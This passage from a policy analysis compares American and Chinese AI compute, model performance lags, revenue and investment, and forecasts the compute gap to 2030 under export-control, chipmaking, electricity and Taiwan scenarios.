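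One objection is that AI systems may automate most of the work but not all of it. If they did 80 per cent of research tasks ten times faster and people did the rest at the old speed, research as a whole would go only 3.6 times faster:

1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 10) ≈ 3.6

Even if the automated tasks took no time, research could become at most five times faster. Its speed would then depend on the people who choose the questions and judge the results, and developers might compete harder for them. Developers would also need fewer researchers, so China's large number of researchers would be less valuable, though its best researchers might not be.

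A second objection is that AI systems that do research need chips for their experiments, just as human researchers do. If a laboratory lacks the compute to test its ideas, a million more a day won't help much, and running the systems that produce them leaves fewer chips for the tests. But this limits the benefit of automation more than it helps China, which has less compute and so faces the same shortage sooner. The shortage would help China only if better ideas could replace large experiments, which is possible but unproven at the frontier.

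Automation will probably make compute more important relative to talent, though how much more depends on how much of the work people still have to do.

Whether people or AI systems do AI research affects which limits each country would accept. Under a cap on the size of training runs, developers have equal compute, so the one with better methods trains the better model. As long as people develop those methods, such a cap favors China, which is strong in talent, and removes much of the value of America's chips. If R&D were automated, the United States could keep its advantage under the same cap by using its remaining chips to run AI systems that look for ways to get more out of each permitted training run. China would then have reason to ask for limits on compute for research as well as for training.

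## What the compute lead buys: model performance, revenue and investment

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China by location and at least 14 times as much by ownership. Yet most estimates from 2026 put China's best models only four to nine months behind the best American models by public release date. The world's AI compute tripled during 2025, and at that rate it would grow sevenfold in about 21 months. Chinese developers therefore release models a year or more sooner than compute alone would suggest. In revenue and investment, however, they trail by about as much as in compute, and by more on some measures.

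### How far behind Chinese models are

Preference tests give the smallest gaps. On Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, the best American model scored 2.7 per cent higher than the best Chinese one in March 2026, according to the AI Index figures in Caixin Global (2026). Arena calculates scores much as chess federations do, so a lead of 400 points means winning ten votes for every one lost. If the leading model had about 1,500 points, 2.7 per cent is about 40 points:

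Share of votes for the American model = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−40/400)) ≈ 56 per cent

This is a small lead, but the percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the percentage would fall to 1.6 per cent even though the votes were the same.

Tests with right and wrong answers show a larger gap. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and found it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, assuming that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. It then measured the lag by finding when American models had reached DeepSeek V4 Pro's ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on this ability scale. Every 200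 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, not public) | 78% | 44% |
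| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | 71% | 32% |

On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model performed about as well as American models only two months older. CAISI's estimate is more credible because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and DeepSeek could not have trained on the two that were not public. But CAISI is part of a government that is competing with China, and outsiders can't repeat those two tests.

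Since 2023, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, has been American. Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. The lag seems to have shortened in 2026. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a similar trend in hacking skills, with the leading open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

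Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, appeared to close the gap entirely. It beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described Silicon Valley as in shock. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, Kimi K3 outscored OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

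But a week after the release, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models. In 41 tasks based on real flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models.

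The newest estimates differ on whether Chinese AI models are catching up with American ones. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence for a gap of 6 per cent in June, down from between 10 and 15 per cent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3 per cent by October, though this figure may not come from the same series. That month Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in hacking skills. Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models.

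### Why percentages and months disagree

The two kinds of estimate partly measure different skills. Any leading model can answer most questions that people type into a chatbot, so votes often depend on style. Long tasks such as breaking into a network reveal larger differences. Gaps between percentage scores also shrink as models approach full marks. A model scoring 90 per cent makes two and a half times as many mistakes as one scoring 96 per cent, though their scores are only six points apart.

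A lag in months also depends on how fast the leader is moving:

Lag in months ≈ gap in points ÷ points the frontier gains per month

Since January 2026, open models have trailed closed models on Epoch AI's index by an average of 8 points, or four months, which implies that the frontier gained about 2 points a month. At 1 point a month, the same 8-point gap would have meant a lag of eight months.

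China may have caught up less than the shorter lag suggests. In late 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on the index and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145, a gap of about 9 points that has hardly changed since. The lag may have shortened mainly because American models began to improve faster, so each month of lag now represents a larger difference in ability.

### Why the model gap is smaller than the compute gap

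Developers can reach similar results with very different amounts of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. xAI trained Grok 4, released four months earlier, with about 5 × 10²⁶, nearly 120 times as many. Grok 4 scored only 2 points higher on the index, which is within the margin of error. The Grok figure is speculative, and xAI may have used its compute inefficiently. GPT-5 used about 16 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored 5 points higher.

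At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s could have completed the Kimi training run in about 12 days using 16-bit numbers, or six using 8-bit ones. A cap of 10²⁶ operations per training run would have prohibited Grok 4 but allowed Kimi, even with 24 times as much training compute. Such a cap would have constrained the United States much more than China, which has less compute.

Falling costs explain a good deal of this. Developers keep finding cheaper ways to reach a given level of performance, so a follower can wait until it can afford what the leader has already done. Suppose that China has a seventh of America's compute, that its own compute triples every year, and that the compute needed to match a given model falls to a third every year:

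Lag = log 7 ÷ log (3 × 3) ≈ 0.89 years, or about 11 months

Costs may be falling faster than that. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the lag would be just over six months, close to the measured lag. The estimate is for running models, though, and training costs may fall more slowly. However, Li's *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (2026) suggests that leading Chinese models may cost about a tenth as much to train as their foreign competitors.

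The lag depends on the logarithm of the compute gap, so even a large increase in the gap adds little to the lag. Doubling the gap from sevenfold to 14-fold would add two to four months.

Chinese developers may also devote a larger share of their compute to training than American developers do. DeepSeek uses more than 70 per cent of its compute for training rather than for serving users, according to Epoch AI research described in 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*. If other Chinese developers did the same and American developers used only 30 per cent for training, a sevenfold gap in total compute would be a threefold gap in training compute. With costs falling threefold a year, the lag would be six months instead of 11. The 30 per cent figure is illustrative, but American developers do have far more paying customers to serve.

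Open publication also helps developers that are behind. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' code and weights (Luong 2026, *Two Loops*), so a Chinese developer can study and adapt a competitor's model soon after its release. American developers can do the same, but those at the frontier have less to learn from models months behind their own.

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the most disputed explanation for the narrower gap between American and Chinese models. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. Chinese officials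 had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason for the narrower gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Analysts quoted in Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026) also thought it was not the only explanation.

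The Decoder sees Kimi K3's weak hacking results as support for the accusation. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, so a company copying their answers would get few examples of this skill. But Moonshot may have put less effort into training the model for hacking. Copying alone also doesn't easily explain how Kimi K3 beat every American model at front-end coding, although a developer that copied several models could combine their strengths.

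However much distillation has contributed to Chinese progress, that contribution depends on American companies releasing their models. A developer needs access to a model before copying it, and then needs time to collect the outputs and train on them. Chinese developers would lose this source of help if American companies kept their best models to themselves.

To some extent, American companies already hold models back. According to Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. The published lags compare only released models. If an American laboratory held each model back four months longer than its Chinese competitor did, a measured lag of six months would really be ten. Even ten months would be much less than the 21 months suggested by the number of chips.

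### Heim's argument for counting total compute

In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim argued that the best single model is the wrong measure of the American lead. Heim compared compute to factory equipment. A company with one production line can make an excellent product, but a competitor with ten can make far more and try out new designs at the same time. Even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so China can gather enough chips for a few competitive ones. But it lacks the compute to support many frontier developers, or to run as many experiments and serve as many users as the United States.

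Heim compared AI systems to remote employees. The number a country can employ depends on its compute, so with roughly ten times as much compute, America could put ten times as many to work in drug discovery, logistics or AI research. The resulting economic growth would help pay for more compute.

Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones in 2025. They did not on Epoch AI's index, but this hardly weakens Heim's argument that the American advantage would survive even if China caught up.

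Greater Chinese efficiency could weaken the American advantage, because a country that needs less compute for each task can run more AI workers on the same chips. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 per cent above it. If these costs reflect the compute used, the largest saving would cut a sevenfold American advantage to a little over threefold.

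A more serious objection is that open-weight Chinese models don't need Chinese chips. Developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026, according to Luong. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where companies can send work to many models, Chinese models handled about 60 per cent of the text processed for American companies, up from less than 10 per cent a year earlier, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*. But Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* notes that independent developers are overrepresented among OpenRouter's customers, and that Airbnb, often cited as an adopter, said its use of Chinese models was limited and ran entirely through American providers.

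Chinese developers gain influence this way but often lose the income. In August 2026 Zhipu (Z.ai) published the weights of GLM 5.3 Flash while selling access to it on OpenRouter. Within 20 days, 26 competitors were selling the same model there, and Zhipu's share of the model's traffic had fallen from 88 to 22 per cent, 张 reports. DeepSeek receives only about 8 per cent of what customers spend on using its models. Much of the rest goes to companies that own or rent enough chips to run them, which supports Heim's view of where the money is.

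Fortune (2026) argues that China's strength is in using AI in industry rather than in building the best model. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) divides the AI industry into eight layers and rates China dominant in connected devices, which include equipment that applies AI outside data centres. It rates the G7 countries and their partners dominant in chips, cloud computing, and digital applications and services, and calls AI models a draw. A robot can run a small model on its own chip, so a shortage of data centre compute may hold back Chinese factories less than Chinese software companies.

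Heim's argument therefore fits AI agents that do office work and research better than it fits factory machines. The agents need a lot of compute for as long as they work, and they could also speed up AI development.

### Revenue, investment and capital spending

So far, the economic figures look more like the compute gap than the model gap.

| | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 to 1 |
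| Capital spending, 2026 (estimates) | about $800 billion | $139 billion | 6 to 1 |
| Annualised revenue of leading developers, September 2026 | $105 billion (two companies) | $11 billion (six companies) | 10 to 1 |

Stanford HAI's investment figures exaggerate the gap because they leave out Chinese state funds. State-owned funds and related institutions supplied about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). If they supplied the same share in 2025, including them would reduce the ratio from 23 to about 17. Their share is larger in chips and servers, at 47 per cent, and banks, most of them also state-owned, supply another 14 per cent.

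Chinese AI start-ups raised $16.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than Stanford HAI's total for China in all of 2025. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together raised about $172 billion in the same quarter, according to Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*.

Capital spending is the most useful of the three comparisons for judging future compute, because it pays for chips and data centres. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* covers 13 listed Chinese companies and forecasts that their spending on AI infrastructure will double in 2026, to 932 billion yuan. This figure is not fully comparable with the American one, which includes all data centre investment. A dollar may also buy more in China, where land and construction are cheaper, according to Caixin Global (2026). But Rhodium Group found that chip shortages had limited Chinese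 spending, so more money would not necessarily have bought more compute.

Companies in both countries are spending about as much as their operations bring in. In the first half of 2026, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 16 billion yuan more than their operations brought in, after a surplus of 170 billion yuan in 2025. The combined surplus of the five American hyperscalers fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026. The American companies made up the difference by borrowing $163 billion in those six months, mostly through long-term bonds. Chinese companies rely more on selling shares and on bank loans, which makes their expansion more dependent on the stock market.

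The leading American developers also earn far more than their Chinese rivals. Anthropic earns about $65 billion a year and OpenAI about $40 billion at current rates, while ByteDance, the largest of the six Chinese companies, earns about $4 billion from AI. These figures are rough. The ByteDance and Alibaba totals mostly count what customers pay to use their models through the cloud, and China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) puts DeepSeek's revenue at half of 张's $1 billion figure. Epoch AI also notes that Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share. The gap is roughly tenfold, though, and would still be large after correcting for these differences.

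Chinese chatbots have many users, but few people in China pay for them. ByteDance's Doubao has about 380 million monthly users. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that text assistants earn little in China and that demand from abroad is driving growth. Some companies are growing very fast from a low base. Zhipu's annualised revenue, for example, rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August.

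Revenue helps pay for compute, which makes up more than half of costs at Anthropic, MiniMax and Zhipu, according to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*. An American developer with ten times a Chinese competitor's revenue can therefore rent many more chips, even if its model is only a few months better. This feedback between revenue and compute is the main reason to doubt that a small gap between models will eventually lead to a small gap in compute.

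Revenue and investment also affect which limits each country's companies would resist. A cap on the size of training runs would leave much of their present revenue intact, because customers would still pay to use existing models. A cap on total compute would threaten the revenue growth that American companies need to repay their debts. Chinese companies have borrowed less through bonds, but investors value Moonshot at about 50 times its annual revenue and DeepSeek at 163 times, compared with 21 times for Anthropic. Those valuations also assume enormous growth, which would be much harder to achieve under a cap that froze existing shares of compute.

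## Forecasts of the compute gap to 2030

In forecasts for 2030, the United States has between three and 17 times as much AI compute as China. The forecasts differ in their assumptions about how many AI chips China will be able to make and how much American compute Chinese companies will still be able to buy or rent.

### How forecasters calculate the gap

Forecasters start with the compute a country has today and update it year by year:

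Compute in the country = last year's compute + domestic production + imports − exports − retired chips

Compute its companies can use = compute in the country + what they use abroad − what foreigners use there

Imports include smuggled chips, so a forecaster has to guess how well the United States will enforce its export controls.

Retiring old chips has little effect on a country's total compute while its supply of new ones grows quickly. If a country's additions grow 2.5-fold a year, scrapping every chip more than four years old removes less than 3 per cent of its compute. If they grow only 1.5-fold a year, it removes about 20 per cent. China would therefore lose a larger share of its compute to chips wearing out if export controls slowed its supply of new ones.

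Electricity limits how many chips can run. Nvidia could make nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, according to Epoch AI. At the Colossus 2 data centre's ratio of compute to power, running them would take 85 gigawatts, more than all American data centres are expected to have at the end of 2026. The real requirement should be far smaller, since Nvidia claims that its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of its Blackwell chips. Compute forecasts therefore depend on chip efficiency as well as the construction of power plants.

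### Huawei and its memory supply

Epoch AI treats Huawei as a proxy for China's chip industry. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips would provide less than 4 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the extremes of the uncertainty.

High-bandwidth memory is Huawei's tightest constraint. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate of that year's production shows how little of Huawei's supply is secure:

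| Memory used | Huawei AI chips, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

A company's memory supply, multiplied by the compute it pairs with each gigabyte, gives its total output. If Huawei relied entirely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its gap with Nvidia would be:

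Gap in output = gap in usable memory × gap in compute per gigabyte

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Huawei would therefore make about 0.5 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 1 per cent in 2028. The memory gap narrows because CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding quickly. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to use 100,000 silicon wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory in 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. But Nvidia keeps increasing the amount of compute it provides per gigabyte of memory. TSMC fits about twice as many transistors into a given area as SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, and Nvidia is also putting more silicon into each chip package.

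The gaps in memory and in compute per gigabyte multiply, so a Chinese breakthrough in only one of them would leave Nvidia far ahead. If China had as much memory as Nvidia in 2028, Nvidia would still make nine times as much compute. If China instead matched Nvidia's compute per gigabyte, Nvidia would make 11 times as much.

The ninefold figure is shaky because it assumes that Nvidia's main chip in 2028 will have 256 gigabytes of memory, while reports have ranged from 192 to about 1,000. If Nvidia used more memory per chip without making the chip faster, it could not build as many chips and its lead would shrink. Still, Epoch AI finds a gap of more than 20-fold even at the extremes of its estimates.

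The 1 per cent forecast also leaves out the half of Huawei's 2026 chips that use slower memory. Including them, Huawei could make about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, a little over 2 per cent of Nvidia's output, with memory that is probably Chinese. Epoch AI excludes them because Huawei's published plans through 2029 include no more chips of this kind, but Huawei could change its plans if the shortage continued.

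Rated speed also understates how useful Huawei's chips are for some kinds of inference. The gap between the two companies' output in 2028 falls to 32-fold when measured by memory speed, again assuming that Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. But software problems can make Huawei's chips less useful than their rated speed suggests. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but couldn't complete the training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

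*Escape Velocity*, by the industry analyst firm Futurum, is more optimistic about China. It describes the memory lag as "one cycle, not one decade" and says China has a chance to catch up in 2028. Futurum is comparing generations of memory, while Epoch AI is mostly concerned with quantity, so they disagree less than they seem to. CXMT could match the quality of Korean memory and still make only a small fraction as much.

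In an optimistic case where China greatly expands its memory factories, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. This would be more than 13 times Huawei's 2026 output, but at most 18 per cent of what Nvidia may make in 2028.

### Why access is wider than production

IFP estimates that the United States produces 50 to 100 times as much AI compute as China but has access to only about ten times as much. It attributes production to the country of the chip's designer, so Nvidia chips made in Taiwan count as American. The tenfold figure comes from IFP's unpublished work, so outsiders can't check it, but it is close to other estimates based on where the chips are located.

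If the two countries used all the chips, these ratios would mean that 80 to 90 per cent of China's compute came from American-designed chips. ChinaTalk's estimates imply about two-thirds. The difference may come from Huawei chips with foreign processors and memory, which ChinaTalk counts as Chinese.

IFP blames four gaps in American policy: approved sales, smuggling, rented chips, and weak enforcement of the rules on foreign factories, which could then make chips for Chinese front companies. The evidence that renting matters has grown stronger. The White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia GB300 chips accessed through a cloud service in Thailand. ChinaTalk had thought that large training runs on rented chips abroad were probably impractical. If the White House is right, China's best model was trained on compute that counts in neither China's chip production nor its chip imports.

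A production forecast is therefore a good guide to the compute Chinese developers would have if the United States cut them off, but not to what they will actually have. IFP thinks tighter controls could raise the American lead in access to compute to well over 100 times, adding several months to the lead in models. In the simple model of lags used earlier for the model gap, a rise in the compute lead from tenfold to 100-fold would add a similar amount, between seven and 13 months.

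### Rhodium's two scenarios

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, forecasts the gap under two American policies. In the transactional scenario, President Trump treats compute as something to trade, and Chinese companies rent American chips from American hyperscalers. In the strict scenario, the government enforces its controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the licences for H200 sales.

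| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement would double the gap in 2027, from about sixfold without it. For that to happen, Chinese companies would have to lose roughly half the compute they would otherwise have that year. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported a forecast in October that the compute Chinese companies rent remotely would grow from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The new American rule on rented chips came a month later and could prevent most of that growth.

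The growth of Chinese chipmaking determines the range for 2030 in both scenarios. It seems to matter much more under strict controls, where the gap could be 17 or five, than under transactional ones, where it could be five or three. But this is partly an effect of using ratios. China's compute as a share of America's would be:

Strict controls: 1 ÷ 17 ≈ 6 per cent, or 1 ÷ 5 = 20 per cent

Transactional controls: 1 ÷ 5 = 20 per cent, or 1 ÷ 3 ≈ 33 per cent

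Faster growth in Chinese chipmaking adds about 14 percentage points under either policy, and moving from strict to transactional controls adds about the same. If the American total is the same in every case, Chinese chipmaking and American policy would therefore matter about equally by 2030.

The fast-growth case looks hard to achieve given Epoch AI's forecast. Nvidia would make almost 300 million H100-equivalents from 2028 to 2030 even if its output stopped growing after 2028. If 72 per cent went to the United States, Chinese companies would have to acquire more than 40 million for the gap to be fivefold. Huawei might supply around half of that in Epoch AI's optimistic case. The rest would have to come from other Chinese chipmakers, unless American growth slowed.

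Rhodium Group also measures the two countries differently, counting only the compute inside the United States but all the compute available to Chinese firms, wherever it is. This excludes the data centres that American developers use abroad, so comparing the compute that each country's firms use would probably show a larger gap.

American policy could affect how fast Chinese chipmaking grows. Jensen Huang and others argue that tighter controls push China towards self-reliance faster. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues instead that weak enforcement would let China make significant numbers of advanced chips in the early 2030s, while strong enforcement, extended to equipment and components, could delay its independence until the late 2030s. Both could be partly right, because chip controls give Chinese companies more reason to buy from Huawei, but equipment controls make it harder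 for Huawei to supply them.

Rhodium Group thinks a muddled outcome between the two scenarios is most likely, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation. The range matters more to negotiators than the midpoint, because a limit that preserved existing shares would look generous to China if its chipmaking were about to stall and punitive if it were about to grow quickly. Beijing knows more than Washington about which is more likely.

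### Equipment controls and stacked chips

The equipment SMIC can buy largely determines how fast Chinese chipmaking can grow. The company has no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it uses older ones that print with deep ultraviolet light. The most capable of these, called immersion machines, shine the light through a film of water to print finer patterns. SMIC can make fairly advanced chips by printing one layer in several passes, but each extra pass adds cost and a chance of error. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2031.

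The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would extend controls on immersion machines from some Chinese factories to the whole country. It would require the administration to negotiate matching rules with allied governments or impose its own. IFP calls immersion machines the most important chokepoint in making AI chips and said in August 2026 that the bill was due to go into the annual defence bill. On 4 December Nanos and colleagues still listed it among the laws to come. Chinese factories would keep the machines they already have, but the act could make rapid growth much harder. It therefore most directly affects whether the strict scenario ends at 17 or five.

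Huawei's main plan for getting around its lithography problem is LogicFolding, a technique that stacks layers of processor circuitry to fit more transistors in the same area. Huawei is starting with phone chips and plans its first AI chip to use the technique for 2030. Nvidia is expected to stack its own chips in 2028, using a much finer manufacturing process.

Stacking large chips is difficult because one defect can ruin a whole piece of silicon. If 70 per cent of small phone chips work, Epoch AI calculates that the same rate of defects would leave only 12 per cent of large AI chips working:

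Chance that both layers work, phone chips: 0.70 × 0.70 ≈ 49 per cent

Chance that both layers work, large AI chips: 0.12 × 0.12 ≈ 1.4 per cent

Huawei could avoid much of this loss by testing each piece before stacking it, or by using smaller pieces. American export controls also don't cover most of the bonding machines it needs. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these machines, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter. LogicFolding is therefore a plausible way for China to do better than forecast after 2030, but it will probably come too late to change the gap much before then.

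### Electricity and local opposition

An electricity shortage could shrink the American lead even if China made no progress. Data centres may use 9 to 17 per cent of American electricity by 2030, up from 4 to 5 per cent in 2024, according to a projection cited by IFP. New transmission projects take about ten years on average to plan, permit and build.

A large majority of Americans also oppose having a data centre in their area, according to a Gallup poll that IFP cites. Opponents blocked or delayed at least dozens of projects in the first quarter of 2026. By August, fourteen states were considering a moratorium, New York had paused permits for new hyperscale sites, and Texas had stopped approving new grid connections until it completed an audit.

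*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses a financial model to compare the returns on data centres in different countries, and finds that they depend more on how quickly a site starts running than on energy prices or taxes. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, which is more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled. Chips make up most of the investment and cost about the same everywhere, so waiting for power is expensive even where electricity prices are low.

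The United States and the United Arab Emirates rank highest in this model, but a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. American companies would then have a reason to build abroad. If they did, the American lead would shrink when measured by where compute is located, but not by who owns it, and foreign governments would have jurisdiction over more of the sites that inspectors might need to visit.

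The effect would be larger if the chips stayed in the United States but sat idle for lack of power. If every new American data centre opened a year late while the supply of compute grew 2.6-fold a year, the United States would have only 38 per cent as much compute in operation as it would without the delay, and a sevenfold gap would shrink to less than threefold. This is an extreme case, but it would narrow the gap by as much as anything in Rhodium's scenarios.

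China, by contrast, has plenty of electricity but too few AI chips. It generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States in 2025, whereas the two were level in 2010. IFP reports that China added more than 430 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity in 2025 alone. Wind and solar plants run well below their rated power, but even a tenth of that capacity would be nearly twice the power capacity of all Chinese data centres. At the efficiency of Huawei's site in Horinger, all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need less than 2 gigawatts. More electricity lets China run inefficient chips, but it can't make up for the shortage of chips. If China's chip production grows quickly around 2030, the country will already have the electricity to run them.

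### A crisis over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan would affect all of these forecasts. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a conflict there between the United States and China would cost about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6 per cent of the world's output, and severely restrict the supply of processors. It doesn't consider war imminent.

Epoch AI found that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the supply of semiconductors. It used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The figure measures how much the whole economy depends on all kinds of chips, so a disruption wouldn't necessarily hurt China's AI compute 2.7 times as much. The United States probably has more to lose in AI chips. Taiwan supplied 94 per cent of US GPU imports as of January 2026, according to the data company Chmura, while China already makes many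 of its own GPUs.

Even if the United States stopped receiving AI chips entirely, it would not quickly lose its lead, because Chinese production is too small. Suppose the world has 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, divided as they are now, so that the United States has 36 million and China has 5 million. If China then added 1 million a year and the United States added none, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would fall from about seven to one to about five to one in two years.

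CFR's *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* recommends that Washington use its dependence on the island to persuade Beijing that stability there is good for business. China's greater economic exposure gives that argument some force. But a Chinese government that cared mainly about the AI race might not be persuaded, because the United States would lose far more new compute than China in a stoppage.

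China could also disrupt American supplies without a war. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, reports that more than 5 per cent of the equipment and materials American chipmakers buy comes from China, which has about 90 per cent of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors. Goujon and colleagues rate China as dominant in critical raw materials. If the United States tightened its equipment controls, Beijing could respond by restricting these exports.

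### How earlier forecasts have done

Earlier forecasters probably underestimated how many chips Huawei would make in 2025. That July, Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cited a reported target of 400,000 and noted that actual production might be lower. In December, McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* also used 400,000 as a middle estimate and treated 800,000 as a very aggressive assumption. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000, though the US Commerce Department's figure was much lower.

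Their broader conclusions held up better. In McGuire's aggressive case, Huawei would produce 2 million chips in 2026 and about 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia. The latest estimate is 1.5 million chips and slightly less than 4 per cent. Blablová and Rahman were right that China would remain behind in hardware. They also thought Chinese chips might match foreign ones in memory speed within a generation if recent progress continued, though they warned export controls could prevent it. Huawei's best 2026 chip has half the memory speed of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and less than a fifth that of the newer Rubin.

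The AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had 75 per cent of advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15 per cent, and expected these shares to last through 2027. Customs data now show shares of 72 and 10 per cent. The forecast was close for the United States but too high for China if only chips located there are counted. It is close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 14 per cent for China, which includes rented chips.

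Forecasts that depended on American export policy have been harder to judge, because the scenarios they considered didn't happen. IFP calculated that the United States would gain 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if there were no exports or smuggling, but less than four times as much if Nvidia could sell its B30A, a Blackwell chip designed for China. The government instead approved the older H200, and smuggling continued. McGuire examined the effect of exporting 3 million H200s in 2026, which would provide more than three times the compute that Huawei is now expected to make that year. Nvidia sold perhaps 100,000 chips to China under license in the quarter it reported in November, far below that pace.

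American controls were one reason, and Beijing's own limits on imports were another. McGuire had thought that Beijing's refusal of the weaker H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. Washington then offered better chips, and Beijing still withheld approval for large-scale imports. This is a problem for Rhodium's transactional scenario, in which the gap falls to five or three partly because Chinese companies use the American compute they are offered. If Beijing prevents this to protect Huawei's market, the gap could stay wide even if Washington is permissive.

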